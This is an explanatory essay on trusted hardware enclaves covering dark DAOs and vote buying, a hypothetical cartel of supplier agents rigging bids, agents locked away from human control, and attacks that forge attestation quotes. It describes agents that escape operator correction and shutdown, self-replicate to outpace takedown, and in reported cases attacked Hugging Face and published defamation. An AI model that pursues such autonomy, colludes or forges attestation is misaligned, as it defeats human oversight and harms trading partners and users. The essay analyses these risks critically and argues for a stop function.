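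Conspirators may even gain more from attestation than honest firms do, because it can help them enforce a deal without a court and without outsiders seeing. A buyer and a supplier who distrust each other can sign a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it, but members of a price-fixing ring can't sue over an illegal deal or publicly build a reputation for keeping such deals.

Researchers first worked out this problem for blockchains, where votes, money and reputations all depend on secret keys.

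### How to rent out a key

A blockchain is a shared public record of accounts and transactions. Whoever holds an account's secret key can sign for it, so people often treat the key and its owner as the same. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet (software that holds keys and signs transactions) to show how easily this assumption fails. Like the protocol for the buyer and the supplier, the wallet uses key encumbrance, but its policies can give several people different rights over one key.

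Suppose Ana wants to sell the use of her account for one vote and keep control of everything else.

1. An enclave running a published wallet program generates a new key pair. The secret key stays inside, so Ana never sees it.
2. The enclave puts the public key in a quote. Ana and the renter both check the quote, so both know which rules govern the key.
3. Ana moves her tokens to the account that belongs to that public key.
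4. Ana adds a policy. Until Friday, the renter may have the enclave sign votes in one named election, and Ana may sign anything else that doesn't interfere with that vote.
5. The enclave checks each request against the policy, then signs or refuses.

Other users of the blockchain see only an ordinary account with a valid signature. Only the renter can cast the vote, and only Ana can spend her money.

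The enclave has to create the key. If Ana had made it on her laptop and loaded it into the enclave later, she could have kept a copy, and the policy wouldn't restrict her. The enclave also needs a reliable record of the rights it has granted, or Ana could rent the same vote to two buyers. The project page for *Liquefaction* describes its policies as stateful, and lists renting, sharing and pooling of both balances and credentials among the uses they allow.

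### The dark DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and rules in smart contracts and votes on how to use them. Blockchain accounts are pseudonymous, and one person can open many, so a DAO can't reliably give each person one vote. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues explain that DAOs therefore typically issue tokens that carry voting rights. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) puts the total held by DAO treasuries at over $17 billion in November 2023, almost double the figure a year earlier.

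Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels warned about on-chain votes in Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018). Vote buying usually fails in political elections, they write, because it is generally a crime, a secret ballot lets the voter take the bribe and vote as she likes, and a voter who keeps her promise has no guarantee that the buyer will pay. On a blockchain, pseudonyms give some protection from prosecution, votes are often public, and a smart contract can hold the bribe until the voter has earned it.

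Daian and his co-authors wrote such a contract for CarbonVote, a system that polled holders of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Holders deposit their Ether in the contract, which votes "yes" with all of it and then returns the deposits with a share of the bribes. The contract works without trusted hardware, but anyone can look up how many votes it bought, and people who care about the system can try to block it.

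A *dark DAO* buys votes in secret. In the design Hacking Distributed describes, the vote buyers run a network of enclaves, and each voter runs a wallet in her own enclave. The wallet attests that it will vote as the buyers direct and proves how many coins it holds. The buyers' enclaves attest that they will pay every voter whose wallet complies. They keep the total pledged secret, possibly even from the buyers, and do nothing until it reaches a preset threshold. If it never does, the plan lapses and outsiders may never learn of it. A voter can move her coins out at any time, but then she loses the payment.

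A small example shows why people would join. Suppose a DAO with a million tokens is voting on whether to pay a contractor $300,000 for work the contractor doesn't intend to do. Holders of half the tokens never vote. Of the other 500,000 tokens, a third vote for the payment and two thirds against, so the proposal would lose by about 167,000 votes. To win, the contractor needs to buy slightly more than that, say 170,000 votes, from holders who wouldn't otherwise vote. It offers 10 cents a token, or $17,000 in all.

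Ana holds 100 tokens. Her share of the stolen $300,000 would be $30, and the contractor offers her $10 for her votes. If her votes decided the outcome, selling them would leave her $20 worse off, but they almost certainly won't. If there is a 1% chance that they do, selling costs her 30 cents on average and earns her $10. Every small holder can reason the same way. In total, the sellers collect $17,000 and lose $51,000.

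A single member who held all 170,000 tokens would know that her votes decided the matter and would want more than $51,000. Widely spread tokens are therefore cheaper to buy, which is a problem for organisations that treat wide ownership as protection. In their 2023 model, Austgen and colleagues similarly prove that the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised. A briber has to reach many people to swing a vote in a widely held DAO, and a dark DAO gives it a way to do so.

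Without attestation, Ana could take her $10 and then vote the other way, or sell her vote again to the other side, and the contractor could collect her vote and keep the money. With it, neither has to trust the other, and the contractor doesn't have to know who Ana is.

The secrecy can also be profitable in itself. Hacking Distributed describes a cartel that quietly gathers enough coins to disrupt a rival currency and then tells its members to bet on a fall in the price. If anyone could see the coins accumulate, the price would drop before the attack and the bet would pay nothing. The cartel could send its signal in a form that members can verify but could also have forged, so a member who leaked it could not prove that it came from the cartel.

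In 2018, the design had serious practical obstacles. Intel had to license software before it could run in a production SGX enclave, and was unlikely to license a vote-buying program. Flaws in SGX could also expose the keys. The licensing obstacle has largely gone, since cloud customers can run any virtual machine they like under SEV-SNP or TDX. Letting voters run the wallet at home is also a weakness, because Ana would physically have the chip meant to restrain her and a reason to break into it.

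In 2023, Austgen and colleagues built what they describe as the first practical dark DAO. Their prototype buys votes in Ethereum DAOs, but its hidden part runs on Oasis Sapphire, a separate blockchain whose nodes execute contracts inside SGX enclaves, so users need neither a licence from Intel nor their own enclave. A second version, Dark DAO Lite, is easier to use but keeps less of the scheme secret.

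### What *Liquefaction* undermines

The 2024 paper extends the idea from votes to almost anything attached to an account. Austgen and colleagues wrote a vote-buying contract on top of their wallet and published the code. They also encumbered an account that holds a "soulbound" token (a credential that its owner can't transfer) from the blockchain research group Flashbots. The credential stays in the same account, as its rules require, but a policy can let other people use that account.

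Many systems rely on a similar rule, which limits what an account can do on the blockchain. But encumbrance changes who controls the account without any transaction that the rule could block.

| System | What it assumes | What encumbrance allows |
|---|---|---|
| Token voting | Each holder decides how to vote | Hidden sale of votes |
| Locked tokens | Investors or staff can't sell before a set date | Sale of the account's future contents now |
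| Soulbound tokens | A credential stays with the person who earned it | Rental of the account that holds it |
| Airdrops (free tokens for early users) | The reward goes to the user who qualified | Advance sale of the reward |
| Quadratic voting | Each account is one independent person | One buyer directing many real people's accounts |

Quadratic voting shows how large the effect can be. A voter pays the square of the number of votes she casts, so ten votes cost 100 credits and a hundred votes cost 10,000. The rising price is meant to stop a rich voter from dominating, but a buyer who controls 100 accounts can cast one vote from each for a total of 100 credits. Checking that every account belongs to a real person doesn't help, because the buyer has rented the accounts from real people.

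Encumbered accounts can also undermine token locks. A start-up may lock its founders' tokens for years so that they can't sell out and leave. If a founder holds the tokens in an encumbered account, she can sell a stranger the right to receive them when they unlock. The lock appears to work because the tokens don't move until then, but the founder has already been paid and no longer has a stake in the company.

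Austgen and colleagues also describe a secret scheme for stealing from an account that needs several people's signatures, which organisations often use to guard shared funds. Suppose any three of five directors can move the money. A dishonest director who looks for partners risks approaching an honest one, who would report her. With encumbered keys, she could pledge hers to an enclave that signs the theft only if two more directors pledge theirs, and otherwise keeps her pledge secret. Shared control works partly because looking for partners is risky, so it protects the money less well when that risk is gone.

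### Proving that a key is free

An application that needs to exclude encumbered keys can't identify them by their signatures, because encumbered and ordinary keys sign in the same way. A standard proof of knowledge, in which someone shows that she knows a secret without revealing it, doesn't distinguish them either. D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) point out in *SPoCK* that an enclave can produce such a proof while giving its owner only limited access to the secret. Several people who each hold a fragment of the key can also produce one together without any of them knowing the whole key.

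Kelkar and co-authors, including several of the *Liquefaction* team, proposed *proofs of complete knowledge* in response. These show that some party has the key in the clear and can use it without restriction. In one method, a special enclave reveals the key to its user and then attests that it has done so. The user can do anything with a key she has seen, so no other enclave can credibly guarantee how she will use it.

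Another method requires so much computation that no enclave could do it alone. Let $x$ be the secret key. In a common kind of proof, the prover picks a random number $r$, commits to it, and answers a challenge $c$ with

$$z = r + c\,x,$$

where the arithmetic is modulo a large fixed number. One answer reveals nothing about $x$, because $r$ masks it. Two answers with the same $r$ reveal it completely:

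$$x = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{c_1 - c_2}.$$

In outline, the prover has to keep the same $r$, answer one challenge after another, and hash each answer until a hash meets a rare target, such as starting with 50 zero bits. That takes about $10^{15}$ attempts on average. A Bitcoin-mining machine that tries ten trillion a second would finish in about two minutes, and a processor that tries a hundred million a second would need about four months. To meet a deadline, an enclave therefore has to send most of its answers to a fast machine outside. Whoever runs that machine can compute the key $x$ from two of those answers and use it without any policy restrictions.

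Hacking Distributed claimed in 2018 that the only defence against bribery by trusted hardware was more trusted hardware. The hashing method is a counterexample, since it relies only on an assumption about speed, but it is inconvenient because even an honest user needs a mining machine. Its designers suggest buying an outdated one. D'Antona and colleagues try to remove that burden by making the prover compute the hashes in sequence. Parties that share fragments of a key must then exchange messages repeatedly, which means that far fewer hashes are needed to defeat them. D'Antona and colleagues also propose a version to counter enclaves, which occupies a large amount of memory throughout the computation.

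Even a perfect proof shows only that somebody knows the key, and that person may not be the one who registered the account. A buyer could generate a key, pay Ana to register her identity under it, and pass the test, because the buyer has complete knowledge of the key. The proof would prevent Ana from renting out her account on limited terms but not from selling it outright.

The proof also does not stop a bribe that depends only on public information. If votes are public, a contract can pay anyone whose vote went the way the briber wanted. The CarbonVote contract does this, so it works even when every voter has full control of her own key.

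Checking proofs on a blockchain costs fees, and the test also rejects honest users who keep their keys in devices that never reveal them, unless they give up that protection. The conflict is more serious for agents, because the cooperative protocol between a buyer and a supplier works only if each firm's stake is under a key that its operator can't use freely. A marketplace that required complete knowledge from every participant would exclude cartels that depend on encumbered keys, but also every agent that used such keys to keep an honest promise.

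### Agents that rig bids

The vote-buying research can be extended to prices, though this is an inference and the case below has not happened. Suppose that three suppliers, each with costs of 80, bid for the manufacturer's contract. If they compete, the winner bids about 82 and earns 2, so each supplier earns about 0.7 per contract on average. The manufacturer would pay up to 100, so the suppliers agree to take turns winning at that price. Each then earns 20 on every third contract, or about 6.7 per contract on average.

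The arrangement is unstable because a supplier whose turn it is to lose gets nothing by keeping to the agreement and 19 by bidding 99. The other two can't sue, but they can respond by competing again, which deters cheating if the suppliers meet often and can see who cheated. Competition authorities add to the distrust by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Cartels do survive for years in some industries, but their members spend effort watching one another, which leaves evidence.

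Attestation could replace most of that effort. The suppliers would run the same program in their enclaves, and it would choose the winner by a private lottery. Each supplier's key for submitting bids would stay inside its own enclave, which would sign a bid of 100 if that supplier had won and a higher bid if it had not. A supplier that wanted to undercut the winner could not sign a lower bid.

The scheme still has gaps. A supplier could bid through a subsidiary with a fresh key, or phone the manufacturer to offer a discount. The ring could close some of these by taking a deposit from each member. If the manufacturer publishes its awards, as public bodies often must, the enclaves could read the results and forfeit the deposit of any member that won out of turn. In the example, a deposit of more than 19 would wipe out the gain from cheating. A demand for complete knowledge of the bidding key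 wouldn't stop this version, because it relies on deposits rather than bidding keys to keep members in line. A secret rebate paid months later would still get around the deposits.

Enclaves could also help the ring to form. Firms that might collude have the same difficulty as the dishonest director, because a rival they approach may go to the authorities. Each firm could instead submit an offer to an enclave that reveals the offers only if all three firms have agreed.

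The ring would still have to solve problems that attestation doesn't affect. New suppliers can enter the market and bid 90. Firms with different costs may not agree on how to divide the contracts. The manufacturer may notice that the same three firms take turns losing, or that it is paying too much.

Confession would become harder, though perhaps by less than a dark DAO's deniable messages suggest. Since anyone can check an ordinary quote, a member that kept its rivals' quotes could show an investigator that genuine chips had run the cartel's program. The rivals could reply that quotes don't show who held the machines, and that the accuser had run the program three times on its own hardware. The evidence would be much stronger if the investigator could match the keys in the quotes to the keys that signed the bids. Designers of a cartel program could avoid leaving such evidence by using a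 protocol whose messages convince only their recipient, so an authority shouldn't count on finding it.

### Legitimate uses and known cases

Austgen and colleagues describe several legitimate uses for the same wallet. For example, a DAO's members could hold their money in one encumbered account and vote inside the enclave. The vote would be private and cost less, because the blockchain would record only the resulting payment.

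Encumbrance could also protect people from *dusting*, in which a stranger sends tiny sums to an account to trace its owner or link the account to tainted money. An encumbered wallet could have a policy of never spending those coins, and its owner could prove that the policy is in force. The project page also mentions new financial instruments. A firm that gives a purchasing agent a key with a spending cap uses key encumbrance in much the same way, except that it wants the manufacturer and everyone else to know about the limit.

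Several of these uses depend on the same secrecy that makes the harmful ones dangerous, so a ban on private policies would also hurt honest users. Applications could instead ask for proofs of complete knowledge only where one person's undivided control matters, as it does in quadratic voting. The *Liquefaction* project page recommends the proofs as a way for an application to opt back in to single ownership.

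DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* covers real vote trading on named platforms, including LobbyFi and Event Horizon, and compares them on transparency and governance risk, among other things. The platforms show that some token holders will sell their votes when it is easy, which is one of the assumptions the dark DAO argument depends on. They don't show that anyone has hidden such a sale inside an enclave.

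In 2023, Austgen and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated a fully functional dark DAO before their prototype. They judged that dark DAOs posed no current threat because most DAOs were too centralised. A few large holders often decide the vote, and an attacker who persuades them doesn't need a hidden market for the votes of thousands of small holders. Austgen and colleagues expected the threat to become realistic if DAOs spread their tokens more widely, and after *Liquefaction* they disclosed the risk to DAOs. A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for most crimes, because a well-built dark DAO would leave little trace.

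## The claim that an agent is free of human control

Some builders of AI agents use enclaves to prove that nobody directs an account, whereas the organisers of a dark DAO use them to hide who does.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art, posted on Twitter (now X). *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) reports that it obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and that a coin its supporters launched reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. Part of its appeal was presumably that a machine wrote the posts, but followers had no way to check this. Nous Research, a company that develops language models, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside. An operator who pastes a model's replies into Twitter by hand can also write some himself or delete the ones he dislikes.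 Even if he promised to forget the password, nobody could verify that he had.

### Handing over the account

On 29 October 2024, Nous Research and members of Flashbots' Teleport project launched TEE_HEE, an agent with sole control of a Twitter account and an Ethereum wallet. In an earlier Teleport experiment, people lent an enclave the right to make one post from their accounts. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, a post on the Flashbots forum, explains that they could withdraw that right at any time in their account settings. For TEE_HEE, the team had to remove every such way for a person to regain control.

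The wallet was easy to put beyond human control because the enclave could generate the key and never release it. A Twitter account is harder, because it starts with a person who knows the password.

1. The team gave the enclave the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that doesn't require a recovery address. The enclave logged in through an automated browser, checked that the account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it had just generated.
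2. The enclave logged in to Twitter, changed that password too, and made the Cock.li address the account's contact address.
3. It deleted any linked phone number, disconnected all apps and ended all open sessions.
4. It obtained an access token, which lets a program use the account without the password, and began to post every 30 minutes.

The email account had to come first, because anyone who can read a Twitter account's email can reset its password. The apps and open sessions mattered because they might have kept working after the password changed.

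Immediately after the handover, the enclave requested a quote from its Intel TDX chip and put the account's username in the field that a program can fill. The code requests such a quote only after it has taken over the account, so anyone who had read the code and matched it to the measurement could conclude that the handover was complete.

Reproducing the agent's measurement from its public code was harder than Nous Research suggested in its announcement. Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the code and do this, but the code only became public about three hours after the announcement, according to the timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Phala, whose Dstack software ran the agent, also acknowledged that the base system image was not yet fully reproducible and encouraged developers to make reproducible program images in future.

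The quote covered the configuration file's hash, but the team couldn't publish the file because it contained API keys (passwords for outside services). Phala describes a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about data without revealing the data. It proved that a file with the attested hash named the right program image. The published version checked only the hash and the line naming the image, so the start-up arguments and other settings stayed hidden.

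The team also built in a way to recover the account. Seven days after launch, the enclave would print the credentials to a log, so that a human administrator could take over the account or pass it to a new agent. Until then, the administrators had no login to the virtual machine, but they could switch it off. From 5 November 2024, followers were therefore no better able to rule out human control than they had been with Truth Terminal, unless the team handed the account to another enclave and published a new quote.

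About an hour and a half after the launch, someone created a coin called $TEE, which reached a nominal value of $45 million. Phala claimed that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent and the coin had no connection. The attestation quote could help show that the agent's program hadn't issued the coin, but not whether any of the developers had bought it.

### The levers that remained

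The experiment supported the narrow claim that, for seven days, the developers did not hold the account's credentials. It did not establish that an AI had written the posts. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models run by other companies, and Nous Research acknowledged that it relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If somebody at OpenRouter had typed the replies, the attestation quote would have been identical. This is very unlikely, but the mechanical turk problem remained unsolved because readers had to trust OpenRouter instead of the developers.

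| Lever | Who held it for TEE_HEE | What the quote established about it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The developers, who wrote it before launch | Nobody changed it later, provided it was in the measured image |
| The model | OpenRouter and the model's provider | Nothing |
| The inputs | Anyone whose posts or messages the agent read, including the developers | Nothing |
| The code | The developers, who could launch a new version | A new version would have a new measurement |
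| Power and bills | Whoever ran the machine and paid for the model | Nothing |
| The Twitter account | Twitter, which could suspend it | Nothing |
| The email account | Cock.li, which could presumably open the mailbox and reset the Twitter password | Only that the enclave had found no recovery options |

The prompt is probably the most important of these. An operator could write "recommend my coin every 30 minutes", lock himself out of the account, and then truthfully say that he can't access it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes the same arrangement in newer agents. Their enclaves hold keys that even the deployer cannot extract, but the person behind the agent still sets its objective and collects its profits.

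*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates two meanings of autonomy that such claims tend to mix. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy" if nobody can stop it from running. A wallet only lets an agent make payments without asking a person each time, so it provides neither. Sealing the wallet's key in an enclave prevents the operator from spending the money, but the operator can still turn the agent off.

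The exclusive-control claim also assumed that the builders hadn't physically attacked the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes such attacks as cheap and fast for anyone with even brief access.

### Later agents

Running the model in an enclave would remove the dependence on OpenRouter. *TEE.CEO*, a later project on the Flashbots forum, does this for one of its two characters, using an NVIDIA H200 GPU in confidential mode. But the program that chooses that character's prompts to the model and acts on the answers runs outside the enclave, whereas TEE_HEE's enclave contained everything except the model.

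Freysa, another experiment from 2024, controlled a prize fund while members of the public tried to persuade it to pay out. Hu and Rong write that persuasion was the only way for people to override its decisions. According to onchainlu's *Freysa*, when the developers update the agent, the new enclave checks the old one. It verifies the chip maker's signatures, confirms that the old enclave ran authorised code, and compares the stored records with their hashes. If these checks pass, it accepts the records, generates new keys and publishes a new quote. These checks establish that the agent's history is intact, but whoever decides which code is authorised can still change the agent.

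Spore.fun goes furthest in excluding its creators. Its agents keep their keys in enclaves on Phala's network of independently owned machines, issue their own coins to raise money, and launch further agents. Hu and Rong report that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents or access their keys. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find such projects more fragile than they seem, because most depend on one source of income, typically new meme coins, that a platform could cut off by changing its policies.

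Companies have since turned the idea into products. Marlin's *Twitter Agent Service* keeps a Twitter account's keys in an enclave and lets other programs there post through it. 0G has a test network on which each agent signs its replies with a key that only its enclave holds. A recipient can check which agent replied but not who wrote its instructions, and each agent is a token with an owner. EigenCloud promises "Zero trust required" for agents including Sovra, a cartoonist that the company says earns its own living and improves with the help of human contributors. Those contributors can presumably also influence it. pkhandavilli (2026), in slides for that year's Confidential Computing Summit, lists attested agent identity as an unsolved problem, with no standard for hardware-backed proof of an agent's code. For now, a counterpart must check separately what each project's quote covers.

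In February 2026, Sigil Wen, whose company makes an agent called the Automaton, described it as the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. It can rent servers and models from his Conway Cloud, which accepts stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) and requires no account or proof of identity. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of agents were already running, but Bankless cautioned that nobody had verified whether Conway worked at a meaningful scale. An operator has one less way to control an agent that pays its own bills, but the agent's payments don't show who else has its keys.

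### The case for locking the operator out

The most practical argument concerns agents that handle other people's money. Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* gives the example of an agent that invests its users' savings. If one person or a small group can reach the agent's keys, the users depend on those people's honesty, however well the agent behaves. The cooperative protocol between the buyer and the supplier also requires that no person or small group can reach an agent's keys.

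Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* aims for agents that persist and act under their own control. It lists seven properties that such agents need, including "immortality", "emancipation" and financial sovereignty. Part of the reasoning is that an agent that uses a model through a company's API stops working if the company withdraws access, while an agent that runs an open model in a rented enclave can keep using the model.

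Ritual also accepts that attackers have broken enclaves before and that attestation doesn't show that a system is morally trustworthy. It writes that "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system". This is hard to reconcile with immortality, because somebody must be able to deprecate the system. Ritual would distribute that power across a shared network, whose members would then have some control over the agent.

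Wen also argues that developing autonomous agents openly is safer than leaving the work to companies that do it in private. Openness would help outsiders study an agent that had gone wrong, but not stop it.

### The objection

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told Wen on 19 February 2026 that he was wrong. According to ForkLog, Buterin thinks that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world, and that today it mostly produces "slop" instead of solving people's problems. Bankless reports that he wants Ethereum to provide guardrails for AI rather than enable unchecked autonomy.

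The operator's access is a risk to users, but it also lets the operator correct mistakes. An agent with a badly written objective, or one that a stranger has manipulated, will carry on until somebody changes it or turns it off. The agent that attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Its developer could still shut it down, but an agent that its developer couldn't reach might have continued for much longer.

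How close anyone is to building such an agent depends mainly on money. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. A level 1 agent runs on a sponsor's accounts and stops when the sponsor closes them. A level 2 agent earns at least what it spends, but shutting down its server still ends it. At level 3 it also buys new servers and copies itself to them, and it survives as long as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

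where the two rates are how fast new copies start and how fast other people shut copies down. A level 4 agent also rewrites its own methods as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues knew of no level 4 agent in April 2026. They mention one agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent that earned $200 a week and ran on that model would have about $32 left for servers, tools and failed attempts. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs that they cite, even strong agents completed only about 2.5%, although newer models probably do better. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent needs to be profitable in only one niche, and only some of the time.

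Enclaves matter most at level 3. An agent that rents servers from strangers has to put its wallet key on them, and the host of an ordinary machine could read the key and empty the wallet. An enclave prevents this, but the host can still switch off its machine. The operator of an agent in an enclave may therefore lose the power to correct it or take back its money, but still be able to stop one copy.

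Hu and Rong argue that responsibility disappears in the same way. The owner of a server can't see what its enclave is doing, the chip maker can't access it, the blockchain processes every valid transaction, and the agent isn't a legal person. A court could punish the person who deployed the agent and still not stop it. A kill switch would defeat the design's purpose, which is to remove the need to trust anyone.

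Their account may be too pessimistic about the people involved. They acknowledge that agents need coin markets and computing providers, which gives outsiders some leverage. There is often an identifiable person who chose the objective and collects the profits, and US courts have been willing to look for that person. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues oppose full legal personhood for agents because it could shield people from liability. An attestation that "nobody controls this agent" could have the same effect.

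A person who can stop an agent may not do so. Longterm Wiki summarises a case in which an anonymous operator ran an agent with almost no supervision, using several model providers so that none of them saw everything it did. The agent published a defamatory post about someone, and the operator left it running for six more days.

### A stop that a counterpart can accept

The supplier can keep some control over its agent, as long as the buyer knows exactly what the supplier can do to the agent and that none of those actions would cheat the buyer. For example, the supplier can put a stop function in the measured code, along with the public key of whoever may use it, and the buyer can read both before trading.

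The stop function should be able to halt the agent but not redirect it. The holder of the stop key could then freeze new deals but not sign payments or choose where the money goes, so a thief who stole the key could disrupt trading but not take the money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two firms, a supplier that halted its agent after the buyer had cooperated, but before its own side had, would effectively defect and collect 5. If the code holds both stakes and returns them when somebody uses the stop, the supplier gets only what it would have had without a deal.

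TEE_HEE's seven-day release was a crude version of this, since anyone could see from the code when human control would return. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes finer controls for agents' wallets, including spending caps, time limits, approved trading partners, emergency revocation and human approval above a set amount. It would enforce the simple limits as close to the wallet as possible and leave judgements, such as whether a trading partner is appropriate, to software elsewhere. *AESP* (2026) describes a working protocol in which agents trade at machine speed within limits a person has set cryptographically. It also notes that nobody had measured the delay, false alarms and inconvenience such control would cause if it covered every transaction.

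The same hardware can make the stop function hard to remove. If the enclave passes its wallet key only to programs with an approved measurement, as Freysa's handover could allow, a copy of the agent without one would start with no money.

The remaining question is who should hold the stop key. Hu and Rong leave open how a system could tell legitimate interventions from illegitimate ones without bringing back the trusted intermediary that its builders wanted to avoid. The supplier could split the key among several parties so that no single one could halt its agent, although the secret pledges described in *Liquefaction* would help dishonest holders find each other. They could do less harm than dishonest directors who share a bank account, because they could only stop the agent. No technical measure forces a builder to include a stop, but a marketplace could refuse agents whose attested code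 lacks one.

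## Forged proofs and extracted keys

A marketplace that refuses agents without a stop function has to trust attestation quotes, as do a buyer that discloses its budget to a measured program and a follower who accepts that nobody controls an account. Researchers have found several ways that a dishonest supplier using Intel or AMD server chips could produce a false quote that passes every check. Some require a cheap circuit board and a few minutes beside the machine, while others require only control of its software.

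### Two ways to make a false quote

A supplier that steals the attestation key from a genuine chip can forge quotes without running an enclave. It writes the agreed program's measurement into a quote, adds the hash of the buyer's nonce and of a public key it made itself, and signs. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the supplier signs the quote after receiving it. The buyer then encrypts its budget to that public key, and the matching private key is in the supplier's ordinary memory, so the supplier can read the budget. A stolen attestation key also works on any computer, so the thief can copy, lend or sell it.

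The supplier can instead leave the key in the chip and tamper with what the chip signs. The hardware has to store the measurement from the time it launches the enclave until it signs the quote. A supplier that can overwrite this record can launch a malicious program, replace its measurement with the honest program's, and let the chip sign. This attack works only on the tampered machine.

According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the signature check "guarantees that the TD Quote was generated by a genuine Intel CPU". That is false if the signing key has been stolen. If an attacker tampers with the measurement instead, a genuine Intel processor still signs the quote, but the buyer doesn't know which program is running.

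### The first thefts

Foreshadow (2018) took keys from Intel's SGX by exploiting out-of-order execution, in which a processor starts later instructions before finishing earlier ones. *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025) cites it alongside Plundervolt (2020), which used software to cause errors in an enclave's calculations. *SGAxe* (2020) took an earlier attack that could read an enclave's memory and used it on the enclaves that Intel itself writes and signs. The researchers obtained Intel's secret attestation key this way and used it to pass off fake enclaves as genuine.

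Intel could recover from flaws like these by updating the processor's microcode (its low-level instructions). Verifiers could then reject machines that had not installed the update. According to *SGX.fail*, AMD's SEV and Arm's TrustZone did not offer this procedure.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts two earlier attacks on AMD's attestation keys. Before SEV-SNP, AMD's SEV signed reports with one fixed key per chip. In 2019, Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that a host could install old, flawed firmware, run its own code on the chip's security processor and read out the key. Because the key never changed, the host could then forge reports for any firmware version, including the patched one. In 2021, Buhren and other colleagues briefly disturbed the supply voltage to make the security processor accept unauthorised firmware, and so obtained the secrets behind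 the attestation keys of three generations of AMD processors. That attack generally required opening the server's case.

AMD's answer to the 2019 problem was the key that changes with each firmware update.

### Why encrypted server memory leaks

Most of the recent physical attacks exploit a choice that chip makers made when TEEs moved from personal computers to servers. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory *deterministically*, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext:

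$$C = E_K(\text{address},\ \text{data}),$$

where $K$ is the encryption key. An eavesdropper on the wires between processor and memory can't decrypt $C$, but can see when the same $C$ returns to the same address, and so when the same data has returned. Suppose that a trading agent writes either "accept" or "reject" to one address in every round. Once the host has watched a round of each kind and seen what the agent did, it can read all the later decisions.

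Signing keys leak in a similar way. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the key from the signature. To save time, signing software fetches precomputed values from a small table, and the secret number determines which ones it fetches. An eavesdropper who can recognize the encrypted table entries can therefore recover the number. In their poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that a single signature was enough to expose an Intel key.

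*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues add that it protected memory against tampering and replay. Intel dropped these protections from its server chips to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, so a fix requires new hardware.

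### WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap, an attack that uses an *interposer*, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Their interposer only reads the memory traffic. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers slowed down an Intel server's memory so that an ordinary logic analyser could record the traffic. They then built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to known values and used it to extract the signing key of Intel's quoting enclave. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this took under 45 minutes.

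The researchers tested the attack on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. On the test version of Secret Network, which runs smart contracts with private data, they joined with a forged quote and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys. In The Hacker News (2025), they said the attack lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection and reading the data.

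WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and therefore to Intel TDX and AMD's newest SEV-SNP chips. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker must also control the server's operating system (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but a supplier that owns the server already does. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

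The researchers extracted the key that Intel's system uses to certify attestation keys, so anyone who steals it can make and certify new ones. Both SGX and TDX depend on this key, so a single theft breaks both. The machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". The researchers signed a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at that status.

They then forged attestation for applications built on Dstack, the Phala software that ran TEE_HEE. An operator with such a key could run an agent like TEE_HEE in ordinary memory, read its passwords, and still show followers a quote that passed verification. Chuang and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX to keep operators from exploiting advance knowledge of them. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead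 of users without detection.

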